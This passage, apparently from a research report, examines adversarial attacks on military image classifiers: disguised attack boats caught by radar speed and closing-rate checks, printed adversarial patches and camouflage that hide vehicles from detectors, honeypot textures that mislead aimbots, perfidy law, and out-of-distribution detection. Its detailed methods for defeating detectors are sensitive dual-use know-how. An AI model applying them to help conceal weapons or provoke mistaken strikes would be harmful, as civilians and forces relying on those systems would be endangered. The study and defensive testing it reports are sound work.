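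An attacker with a real fishing boat doesn't need an adversarial patch. Physical disguise requires no knowledge of the detector, works on human lookouts as well as cameras, and passes the presence check. The study did not measure how often a disguised boat gets a benign label. It assumed the disguise had worked and examined what the port could do next.

### Checking the camera's label against the boat's motion

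Reifschneider proposes comparing the class assigned from camera images with the motion measured by radar. An attacking boat can look like a pleasure craft, but it has to travel towards its target. The attacker can choose the boat's speed and route, but Reifschneider assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the radar's measurements of them.

One check flags a boat that moves faster than is normal for its class. The other flags a boat whose distance to the protected site shrinks faster than normal. This closing rate equals

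closing rate = v cos θ

where v is the boat's speed and θ is the angle between its course and the direct line to the site. Boats labelled recreational set off the speed check above 21.9 knots and the closing-rate check above 10.9 knots. The second limit is much lower because harmless pleasure boats often go fast but seldom head quickly towards a berth or an anchored ship.

The study set the limits using recorded harmless traffic, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent for each check. No public recordings of real attacks exist, so Reifschneider took recorded approaches by ordinary vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. The table shows the share flagged when a boat labelled recreational began its attack within 4 nautical miles of the site.

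| Simulated approach | Speed check | Closing-rate check | Either check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, 10 knots | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Straight, 15 knots | 12% | 94% | 93% |
| Straight, 20 knots | 12% | 95% | 94% |
| Straight, 30 knots | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 60° off the direct line, 20 knots | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| 70° off the direct line, 30 knots | 99% | 27% | 99% |

The last column can be a point lower than the one before it because the closing-rate check could not score every approach. Movements in the original harmless recordings triggered the flags at 10 knots and most of the speed check's flags at 15 and 20 knots, so these flags are not real successes.

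The last two rows show how the checks complement each other. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, the boat closes at about 10 knots, just under the limit, and usually escapes both checks. If the attacker speeds up to 30 knots and steers farther off the direct line to keep the closing rate low, the speed check catches the boat.

An attacker who stays below both limits takes longer to arrive. From 6 nautical miles, a boat closing at less than 10.9 knots needs at least 31 minutes, which gives patrols and lookouts longer to notice it. The attacker can recover some of this time by turning straight towards the site at the end. When the boat on the 60-degree path turned at 1 nautical mile, the checks flagged 92 percent of attacks, but with a median warning of half a minute. Attacks that began within 1 nautical mile gave no useful warning.

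On harmless traffic held back for testing, the closing-rate check alone gave false alarms in 4.3 percent of encounters, and the two checks together in 4.9 percent. Together, they wrongly flagged 31 of 253 recreational boats, or 12.3 percent. At a port where 200 such boats approach on a summer day, that would mean about 25 false alarms, probably on a day with no attack. False alarms were more common for boats that came close to the site. The closing-rate check flagged 31 percent of the harmless trips whose recordings were used to simulate attacks.

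All of these tests were digital or replayed; nobody put a patch on a real hull or sent a disguised boat past a real camera. Motion data from ships' transponders, which broadcast a vessel's position and type, stood in for radar. The data covered one week on the US coast in June 2023 and excluded small boats without transponders. Real radar loses tracks and confuses neighbouring boats with each other, especially in crowded water. Reifschneider presents the checks as a way to decide which boats deserve attention first, and advises against using them to intercept boats automatically.

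### Suspicion of real fishing boats

Once an armed group has used fishing boats as weapons, looking like a fishing boat is weaker evidence that a boat is harmless, because hostile boats can look the same. A visible crew is also weaker evidence, because dummies have been used to imitate one.

The defender then has to rely on other signs, many of which innocent boats also show. Small craft are not required to carry a transponder and often don't, so the lack of a signal is normal. A skipper hurrying home before a storm, or seeking help from a large ship, may approach the ship as quickly as an attacker would. This risk to fishermen can be inferred from the study, which does not count cases of fishermen being stopped or shot at by mistake.

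Its figures are also least informative about fishing boats. The checks raised no alarm in 43 harmless fishing encounters, but with so few encounters the true false-alarm rate could still be around 7 percent. Those boats carried transponders and sailed off the United States. An unregistered skiff off Yemen may move quite differently, so a navy there would need to record local traffic before setting any limits.

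Retraining the camera's network could put real fishing crews at greater risk. If engineers add pictures of converted fishing boats labelled "hostile", the network learns to associate that label with hulls, nets and paint that ordinary fishing boats share, because the pictures don't show any hidden explosives. The network may then miss fewer disguised boats but give real fishing boats higher "hostile" scores.

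### Ruses and perfidy

The law treats decoys and disguise differently. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without abusing the protection that the law gives to civilians and others. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples, as does CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. A plywood howitzer, for example, is lawful because howitzers have no special protection.

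The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to grant it, intending to betray that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples, so an explosive boat that passes as a fishing boat until it reaches a warship and kills sailors would probably qualify. In a 1995 decision reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal treated the prohibition as applying to internal conflicts too, and cited a Nigerian ruling that rebels must not pretend to be civilians during military operations.

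The prohibition on perfidy does not cover a disguised boat that destroys only an empty pier, because no one is killed, injured or captured. Nor does it cover a missile launcher hidden under a lorry's canopy, as long as the disguise serves only to keep it from being found. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual, which CCDCOE quotes, suggests that feigning protected status to capture enemy personnel may not be prohibited. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* examines whether the present law does enough to prevent such abuses. Because the treaty refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, it is unclear how the ban applies when a disguise misleads only a program.

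An enemy's perfidy does not turn real fishermen into lawful targets, and the presumption in Article 50(1) still protects them if their status is in doubt. Decoys are lawful, so a force has to expect them and test its classifiers against them. Plywood howitzers cost about $500 each, so adding them to a test range would be cheap.

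## Inputs computed to mislead a classifier

A classifier gives a plywood howitzer a high howitzer score because it looks like a howitzer, and it would fool many people too. An adversarial input can score just as high while looking like a brick wall to a person, because its maker has calculated which changes to the image will move the classifier's output most.

### Many small changes in the same direction

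The calculation is easiest to follow in a classifier much simpler than a deep network. Suppose a program chooses between "tank" and "not a tank" by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, plus a constant b:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

With only two classes, the softmax formula gives "tank" a confidence of 1 / [1 + exp(−score)].

The image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. For a certain harmless image the score is −1, so the confidence in "tank" is 27 percent. An attacker now raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change raises the score by only 0.0005 on average, but all of them push the same way, so together they raise it by

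10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

The score is now 4 and the confidence is 98 percent. A change of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A person might notice it as faint grain in a clear sky but would probably miss it in a hedge.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes typically shift the score by about 0.05, a hundredth of the shift from the calculated pattern. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2014, and it partly explains why a network can work well despite ordinary sensor noise and still fail on a faint calculated pattern.

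Close to any given image, a deep network behaves much like a linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. Engineers compute gradients during training to find out how to adjust the network. An attacker who has a copy of the network can use them to find out how to adjust the image instead. The gradient shifts as the image changes, so the attacker changes the image slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Hein and colleagues used a search of this kind in 2018 to raise a network's mean confidence on noise to 1.000.

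Someone who paints a truck cannot control the individual pixels in an enemy's camera, so physical attacks usually use a patch, which can change a small area by any amount and leaves the rest of the scene alone. Because distance, angle and light vary, the attacker simulates many views and chooses the pattern that works best on average. That pattern is weaker in each view than one made for a single picture.

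### Hiding, and two kinds of false label

An attacker may want a detector to miss a military object, to label it as civilian, or to label a civilian object as military. Making the detector miss an object is easiest because the object's score only has to fall below the threshold. If a detector marks everything that scores above 0.5 and gives a truck a score of 0.57, a drop of 0.08 is enough. To change the label, the attacker must also make the detector report another class in the same place.

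Hiding an object from a detector mostly harms the force that relies on the detector, although a program that misses people could also lead planners to underestimate how many civilians are near a target. Military equipment falsely labeled as civilian is more dangerous to that force than hidden equipment, because the label acts as a disguise. A civilian object with a high "tank" score puts civilians at risk, and a rule that accepts any score above a threshold would treat the object as a confirmed tank. An armed group could use such an object as a decoy to make an enemy waste missiles, and might also use it to provoke a strike that discredits the enemy.

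Most experiments test only whether objects can be hidden from a classifier, including four from 2026, three on aerial images and one on camouflage clothing. A study of a video game tested hiding and also caused harmless walls to be classified as targets. There is little evidence on making military objects look civilian to a classifier, and Reifschneider's patches for uncrewed boats never changed a hostile label to a benign one.

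### From the school bus to the printed patch

The two best-known results are more than seven years old and come from civilian research. In one, small changes to photographs of school buses made a network label them ostriches. In the other, a network labeled a 3D-printed turtle with a calculated pattern on its shell a rifle. This showed that an adversarial input could be a solid object viewed from different sides.

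Other researchers printed their patterns on paper and cloth. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes several of these attacks. Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, Eykholt and colleagues altered road signs, and Thys and colleagues printed a patch that hid its wearer from a person detector. Den Hollander and colleagues designed patches to hide vehicles from an aerial detector and found that the patches worked less well from farther away.

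Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, use the bus and the turtle to argue for human control over autonomous weapons. The law protects a school bus in normal use, so a weapon that misidentifies one could have catastrophic results. A human operator would never mistake the altered bus for an ostrich, because the changes that mislead the network hardly affect what a person sees. A human who takes a real part in the decision can therefore act as a "fail-safe". Amoroso and colleagues add that these weaknesses are inherent in current deep learning and have no ready fix, and that an attack may suddenly make a predictable weapon unpredictable. They argue that this uncertainty justifies precautionary regulation that sets a high bar for human control.

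The bus mistaken for an ostrich is the less worrying of their examples, because ostriches are not military targets. The turtle is closer to the danger they have in mind, because the classifier labelled a harmless object as a weapon.

Amoroso and colleagues' argument is convincing when the operator looks at the scene, but weaker when the operator sees only a label and a score, or has a few seconds to approve a list. They concede that an attacker can also mislead a system that merely advises people, and can even corrupt the explanations it produces. In an experiment they cite, a program correctly labelled a slightly altered photograph of a truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. People also cannot be relied on to spot a good decoy. The argument shows that such errors can happen, but not how often an enemy could cause them in the field, which depends on how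 well the patterns work outside the computer.

### What survives printing and real viewing

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared digital patches with printed ones. They targeted YOLOv3, an older detector that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. The attacker knew everything about the detector. One patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on the car's roof. The other was a set of 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. They filmed the printed versions from about 40 metres up in a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The table shows how much each patch reduced the detector's score for the presence of a car.

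| Patch | On screen | Printed, side street | Printed, car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% | 25–79% |
| Around the car | 86% | 25–57% | not given |

The strips were more effective than the roof patch in edited images but less effective outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground depend on exact placement, whereas a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. An army that tested its detector only on edited images would have misjudged which attack was the greater threat.

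The roof patch's results look strong but need careful interpretation. The two measures differ slightly, because nobody can film the same moment with and without a patch. A car can also be detected despite a lower score. A score of 0.95 would fall to about 0.24 after a 75 percent reduction, but only to 0.71 after a 25 percent reduction, which is still above most thresholds. The printed figures compare a patched car with a bare one, so some of the drop may come from covering the roof. On screen, a random pattern cut the score by 29 percent. The table of printed results also credits a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the filming may date from then.

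Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of covering the roof. In a simulated city with ten vehicles, they used seven to compute a decal two metres square and tested it on the other three in 2,534 images. As a control, they put an ordinary printed design of the same size in the same place. They counted an attack as successful if a model detected the vehicle without the decal but not with it.

On four detectors, which draw boxes around vehicles, the calculated decals succeeded in 2.9 to 6.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.1 to 4.9 percent for the ordinary design alone. The calculation added at most 2.6 percentage points for any one detector. Depending on the detector, between about a third and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having any decal on the roof, so success rates published without an ordinary decal as a control are hard to interpret.

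Segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, were often easier to fool. But even for SegFormer-B0, one that the attacker knew completely, the effect depended heavily on the camera's height. These figures are for views from almost directly above.

| Camera height | Images | Vehicle lost |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 68 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 55 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 60 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 55 | 4% |

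As the camera climbs, each pixel covers more ground and the decal's finer texture blurs. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide. Angle also affected the success rate, which across all heights was 29 percent within 10 degrees of the vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees.

In another test, Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 images, and the decals hid all 24 vehicles. The single decal meant for every vehicle and view hid only 10. Attackers therefore do much better when they know the exact picture in advance, which is why demonstrations on edited pictures often look very effective. Someone who sticks a decal on a truck does not know where the drone will be.

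Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from scaled-down distances. Twenty-one pairs of photographs matched the simulated range of heights, and the decal failed in every one. With so few pairs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 percent, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1 percent, so the result does not show that printing weakened the attack. The decal succeeded once in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. The researchers stress that tests on toy-sized models are not evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

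### The cost of real ink and a plausible appearance

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average 46 percent less vivid than the requested ones. They then computed one set of decals from evenly spaced screen colours and another from the colours their printer could produce, keeping all other settings the same. The table gives average success over three runs for four of the models.

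| Model | Ordinary design | Screen colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

The limit on ink clearly strengthened the attack on three of six ordinary segmentation models. It weakened the attack on two of the four detectors and on CLIPSeg, which takes its classes from typed phrases. Tests with eleven more decals ruled out duller colours, or fewer of them, as the reason for the stronger attacks. Decals in three random palettes with the same number of colours, and nearly the same lightness and vividness, had success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent. The particular hues evidently matter, but nobody yet knows why.

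Making the decal look plausible reduced the attack's success far more. The strictest version left out detail too fine for the camera, kept its surfaces smooth, used a fixed palette and stayed close to an ordinary cargo marking. With a decal 1.2 metres wide, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2 percent without limits to 0.1 percent with all of them. The limits cut the number of values the attacker could adjust from 196,608 to 378. With a two-metre decal seen from nearly overhead, success fell from 55.5 to 22.3 percent, even though the restricted version was computed with twice as many steps. A conspicuous pattern therefore works better against the targeted software, but it is also easier for a human observer or a patch-detection program to notice.

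Soldiers already wear odd patterns, so camouflage designers start from a different position. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from two German research institutes, used fixed camouflage palettes and calculated only the shapes of the coloured areas. When computer-generated people wore random patterns in these colours, the detector YOLOv10 had an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70. Average precision measures detection accuracy, counting both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The calculated shapes reduced it to between 0.26 and 0.29.

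Most of the effect vanished when the same shapes appeared in another palette. That may be a serious weakness in practice, since dyes fade, mud covers cloth and evening light changes colours. All the tests were digital, and the study includes no claim that real uniforms would work.

### Attacks on models the attacker does not know

Armies don't publish their targeting software, so an attacker would usually have to compute a pattern on another model and hope that it also fools the army's. Researchers call this transfer, and its success varies widely. Shrestha and colleagues computed their decal on SegFormer-B0 and one detector. It succeeded 77.5 percent of the time against DeepLabv3-R101, which they hadn't used to compute it, but only 1.7 percent of the time against SegFormer-B2, a larger model from the same family as SegFormer-B0. An attacker could not have predicted this from how closely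 the models are related.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported much stronger transfer in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. They trained an image-generating program to repaint whole vehicles in the style of their surroundings, or of something common in the scene such as trees or grass, while lowering a known detector's confidence. They tested it on aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand. The table gives average precision, here in percent and with a looser standard for how well a box must fit the car.

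| Detector tested | Unaltered cars | Repainted to fool Faster R-CNN | Repainted to fool ViTDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98% | 23% | 11% |
| ViTDet | 98% | 34% | 12% |
| YOLOv5 | 97% | 32% | 39% |
| YOLOv8 | 95% | 19% | 25% |

Detectors the attacker did not know had almost as much trouble finding the repainted cars as the detectors the attacker knew. When multimodal language models were asked whether a vehicle was present, their accuracy fell from 96 percent to about 11 percent.

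Some of this is probably ordinary camouflage, since a car painted like the grass around it is hard for any observer to find. These figures do not separate that effect from the part aimed at the detectors. The program edited finished photographs without modeling a vehicle's three-dimensional shape or its appearance from other angles. In the one physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the edited pictures onto 3D-printed models and saw a clear drop in confidence. A real car would need new paint whenever it moved to different ground, so they also tried styles meant to suit a whole type of scene.

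The camouflage clothing also transferred to other detectors, though less evenly. Its pattern was designed using only one version of YOLOv10, but it lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37 across four generations of YOLO detectors. The drop ranged from 0.18 to 0.51, depending on the version. These detectors all belong to one family and were trained on the same public photo collection, so they may share weaknesses that an unrelated military model would not have.

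### False targets in a video game

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player*, provide the clearest test of a harmless surface that registers as a target. They wanted to stop cheating in shooting games. Some players use an aimbot, a program that finds opponents on the screen with an ordinary object detector and points the gun at them. Normal anti-cheating software has trouble catching it because it never touches the game's memory.

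Researchers made wall textures that looked natural to people but that an aimbot detected as players. They started from 24 surfaces in the game *Counter-Strike 2*, such as brick, plaster and sand, made ten versions of each, and rendered every version from 512 combinations of distance and angle, for a total of 122,880 pictures. In 96.9 percent of the pictures, the aimbot's top detection was the false target, with a score above its normal threshold of 0.4. The mean confidence was 79.3 percent. Nothing on the wall resembled a person, and most questionnaire respondents could not tell the altered surfaces from the originals.

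Wang and colleagues identified the cheating in all 20 matches with real players using the aimbot, because it locked onto the false targets so often. They also put patterns on the players' own figures to hide them from the detector. The patterns kept the detector's score below the threshold in 85.1 percent of pictures, but in only 39 percent when the figures were distant and seen from one side.

They computed the wall textures using the smallest YOLOv5 model, but the aimbot used the next size up. The results against other model sizes were as follows.

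| Detector | Drawn to the false target | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n (used to make the textures) | 100% | 95% |
| YOLOv5s | 97% | 79% |
| YOLOv5m | 85% | 67% |
| YOLOv5l | 59% | 43% |

A threshold of 0.95 would have rejected many of the false targets on the aimbot's own model, where the mean score was 79 percent. It would have done much less against an attacker with an exact copy of the detector, where the mean was 95 percent. The attacker's calculation pushes the score towards 1, so a higher threshold makes the attack harder but doesn't require a different method. People who rely on the score have no warning when the attack succeeds.

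The experiment ran entirely in rendered scenes, so the textures were never printed, photographed through a real lens, or exposed to rain or dirt. The tests covered only flat walls seen within 20 degrees of straight on, over a narrow range of distances, and the game's designers could place the textures wherever they liked. In a war, someone who wanted to draw missiles onto an empty wall might well find a plywood howitzer cheaper and more dependable. Unlike the howitzer, the wall would not fool an operator who looked at the picture, so the human fail-safe proposed by Amoroso and colleagues should work best in this situation.

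### How much an opponent could know and try

Sceptics can point out that, in these results, attacks that are highly effective on a single edited picture consistently become much weaker when one pattern has to work for many vehicles. Height, viewing angle and printing usually weaken them further. Hartnett and colleagues, whose work Shrestha and colleagues summarise, tested printed patches against overhead detectors. They concluded that the attack was substantially harder than under the conditions of earlier studies, and that the real threat may be lower than those studies suggested. An enemy seldom knows which model a weapon uses or how its makers trained it. A drone also films many frames as it approaches, so its detector may still find the vehicle if the patch fails in only some of them.

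The strongest reply is that an opponent may be able to get the model or one close to it. Developers often start with an open model and train it further on pictures of the objects it has to find, as Woo and Lee did with YOLOv3. An opponent can download the same open model and compute patterns on it. The opponent might also recover a crashed drone and copy its software, which would give exact knowledge of the network. None of these experiments shows whether fielded weapons use open models, or how well a pattern still works after a military has trained the model further, so outsiders don't know how large this risk is.

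An opponent can also try many designs. If each has a 5 percent chance of working against an unknown detector, and the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 50 works is about 92 percent. The random palettes had success rates from 3.5 to 13.6 percent, which suggests that testing several similar designs and picking the best can help. Testing on a downloaded model requires little more than computer time. Battlefield feedback is much less informative, because a drone may skip a vehicle for many reasons and the opponent has to work out whether the paint was one of them.

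A failed attack can also mislead the detector's owner. Shrestha and colleagues first attacked a segmentation model called UPerNet-Swin-T with full knowledge of it and succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time, hardly better than the ordinary design. They then found that their calculation had broken down, corrected it and reached 5.9 percent. That rate is still modest, but a buyer who relied on the first test would have thought the model more resistant than it was.

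## Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and their limits

A classifier can give high confidence scores to inputs containing new vehicles, snow or patterns calculated to fool it, so engineers often add an out-of-distribution detector to check whether its answer should be trusted. The detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. In the invented case, the classifier would still output "tank, 0.98" for the combine harvester, but the operator would see a warning beside it.

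Researchers have proposed many of these detectors. *TriScore* (2026) compares a new one with 15 others that work on a trained classifier without retraining it. Many detectors are good at rejecting inputs that look nothing like the training images, but they are usually much worse at rejecting unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones, such as a harvester that looks like a tank.

### Two ways to measure a detector

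Researchers usually report the false positive rate at 95 percent acceptance alongside the AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the familiar input scores higher than the unfamiliar one. To calculate the false positive rate, they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of familiar test images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. A false positive here is an unfamiliar image accepted as familiar.

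Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different false positive rates, meaning the share of unfamiliar images they accept as familiar. Suppose each detector's threshold rejects only the lowest-scoring 5 percent of familiar images. The first detector scores 80 percent of unfamiliar images below every familiar image and the other 20 percent above every familiar image, so its AUROC is 80 percent and its false positive rate is 20 percent. The second gives every unfamiliar image a score higher than exactly a fifth of the familiar images. Its AUROC is also 80 percent, but it accepts every unfamiliar image.

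Engineers can set the 95 percent threshold before a war because they need only familiar images to do it. But the false positive rate depends on which unfamiliar images they test.

### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest detector rejects an input whose highest softmax probability is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) dates this method to 2016. It fails whenever the network is confidently wrong. For example, Li and colleagues found that it did about as well as guessing at distinguishing pictures of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

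Energy scores, which followed in 2020, also use the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, the energy score is

familiarity = log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The harvester's raw scores of 6.0, 1.8 and 1.0 give an energy score of 6.02. Another object with raw scores of 0, −4.2 and −5 would get the same confidence of 0.98 but an energy score of only 0.02. If real tanks usually have energy scores around 6, a threshold of 3 would reject the second object and accept the harvester. Energy scores were among the measures that let most unfamiliar images pass in the ImageNet tests by Li and colleagues. Because a ReLU network's raw scores can keep growing as inputs get more extreme, a very strange input may have a very high energy score.

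A third approach ignores the raw scores and measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training images. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

familiarity = −min over c of (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

Here f is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. Dividing by the normal variation gives unusual departures more weight. Suppose one feature typically varies by 1 and another, independently, by 10. If a vehicle differs from the average tank by 5 in both, the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance and the second adds only 0.25.

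Using features to detect unfamiliar objects fails if an object, such as a harvester, has the same features as a tank. It can also fail if only a few features differ, because hundreds of similar ones may obscure them. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the choice that worked best for one collection made detection worse on two others.

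Li and colleagues found that adding a distance score to a confidence score helped some networks recognize textures as unfamiliar, but had no clear advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar images.

### Disagreement among several networks

Engineers can also train several networks on the same images, starting from different random weights, and treat disagreement among their outputs as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. If three networks each give "tank" a score of 0.5, the match suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If they give it 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is the same but the scores differ, perhaps because the training images did not determine how to classify such a picture. Comparing the scores is useful because an ordinary blurry picture of a tank can also get a low confidence score.

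The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake. If each has learned that a heavy body with a long tube is a tank, they will all classify the harvester as a tank. Running five networks also takes about five times the computing power of running one, which matters on a small drone.

More training data can make disagreement between networks less useful for detecting unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues argue that unlimited images of the known classes would remove the remaining uncertainty about the network's weights, and with it the disagreement, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist. They tested this by estimating the uncertainty in the weights of a final layer that sorted aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, this uncertainty shrank and detection performance fell towards that of a single network.

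### Training on noise and outside images

The methods above leave the training images alone, but engineers can also train the network to have low confidence on images that belong to none of its classes. In 2018 Hein and colleagues did this with noise. They made half of it by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing pixel values at random, then blurred it so that it contained larger shapes. Their first method, CEDA, minimises

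average loss on labelled images + λ × average log of the top confidence on noise

With ten classes, the second term is lowest when the network assigns each class a probability of 0.1. The experiments set λ to 1 and used equal amounts of labelled images and noise. The second method, ACET, searches around each noise image for the small change that raises the network's confidence most, then trains the network on the altered image instead of the original.

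The table shows the false positive rate at 95 percent acceptance for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |

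The improvement on house numbers is large, even though neither method used house numbers in training. ACET did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 8.44 percent, compared with 8.87 percent for ordinary training. But the methods made almost no difference on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other things. This is the closest of these tests to the harvester problem, because CIFAR-10 has cars and trucks, while CIFAR-100 includes tractors and tanks.

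The same pattern appeared in networks trained on handwritten digits. ACET cut the share of clothing pictures that passed as familiar from 12.1 to 0.3 percent, but the share of handwritten letters only from 37.4 to 31.3 percent. Letters look more like digits than like the noise used in ACET's training, and Hein and colleagues observed that confidence is harder to reduce when unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the familiar ones.

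Networks trained with ACET can also still become overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues could push the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9 percent confidence by multiplying random noise by a large enough factor, although ACET raised the median factor needed from 8.1 to 45.3.

Real photographs seem to work better than noise as training examples of unfamiliar inputs. Training on pictures from another collection in this way is called outlier exposure. *RankOOD* (2025) compared its own method with many others on unfamiliar images that resembled the training classes, and only outlier exposure did better. But the benefit can be small on radar images, as it was for the held-out military vehicles in Inkawhich's tests.

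Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at recognising familiar objects in changed conditions. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at rejecting most kinds of new object, but it was less accurate on ordinary test images and lost more than 10 percent of its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones. A military network trained this way could correctly reject more unfamiliar vehicles, such as harvesters in summer, but misidentify more tanks in winter.

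### A class for "none of these"

Engineers can give the network an extra class and train that class on outside examples, instead of teaching the network to be unsure. Li and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers to train the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class trained on houses and trees may therefore do little to stop a network from misclassifying harvesters.

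Rashid and colleagues designed an extra class that also covers extreme inputs. An ordinary class's raw score is a weighted sum of the features. For the extra class they square each feature first and allow only positive weights:

score of "none" = w₁f₁² + w₂f₂² + … + b

As the features grow, their squares grow faster, so the score for "none" eventually exceeds the score for every other class. Rashid and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction for ReLU networks. In the earlier numerical example, the "tank", "truck" and "howitzer" scores grew by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 per unit of distance. Suppose the score for "none" is 0.1 times the square of the distance.

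| Distance | "Tank" score | "None" score | Confidence in "tank" | Confidence in "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 18 | 40 | below 0.0001 | above 0.9999 |

Without the extra class, confidence in "tank" was 0.981 at distance 10 and 0.9997 at distance 20. Adding the extra class fixes the fault that Hein and colleagues found, but at distance 5 the network still gives "tank" by far the highest probability. A harvester on a clear day has features of ordinary size, so whether the network puts it in the extra class depends on the outside examples.

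### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single answer with a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated.

Engineers first set aside some labelled calibration images, say 99. For each image, they calculate an error value, which is 1 minus the share the classifier gave to the correct label. They take the 90th smallest value, because 90 is 90 percent of 100, the number of images plus one. If that value is 0.30, the set for any new image contains every label with a share of at least 0.70.

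If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its error value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label.

The guarantee does not cover images of harvesters, because they don't come from the same source as the images of tanks, trucks and howitzers. If the network gave "tank" a share of 0.98 for a harvester, the set would contain only "tank", which looks like a very definite answer. If 30 percent of the images show harvesters, the sets contain the correct label only about 63 percent of the time, because the 90 percent rate applies to the other 70 percent and no set contains "harvester". Even for familiar images the rate is an average, so it could be 97 percent for trucks and 75 percent for tanks.

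Engineers can use the same ranking argument to build a detector that flags any input whose familiarity score would rank in the lowest 5 percent of the calibration scores. This limits false alarms to 5 percent of familiar inputs, but does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs pass.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The usual tests separate unfamiliar inputs that are similar to the training data ("near") from those that are very different ("far"). According to the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), CIFAR-100 is a near case for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and images of house numbers are a far one.

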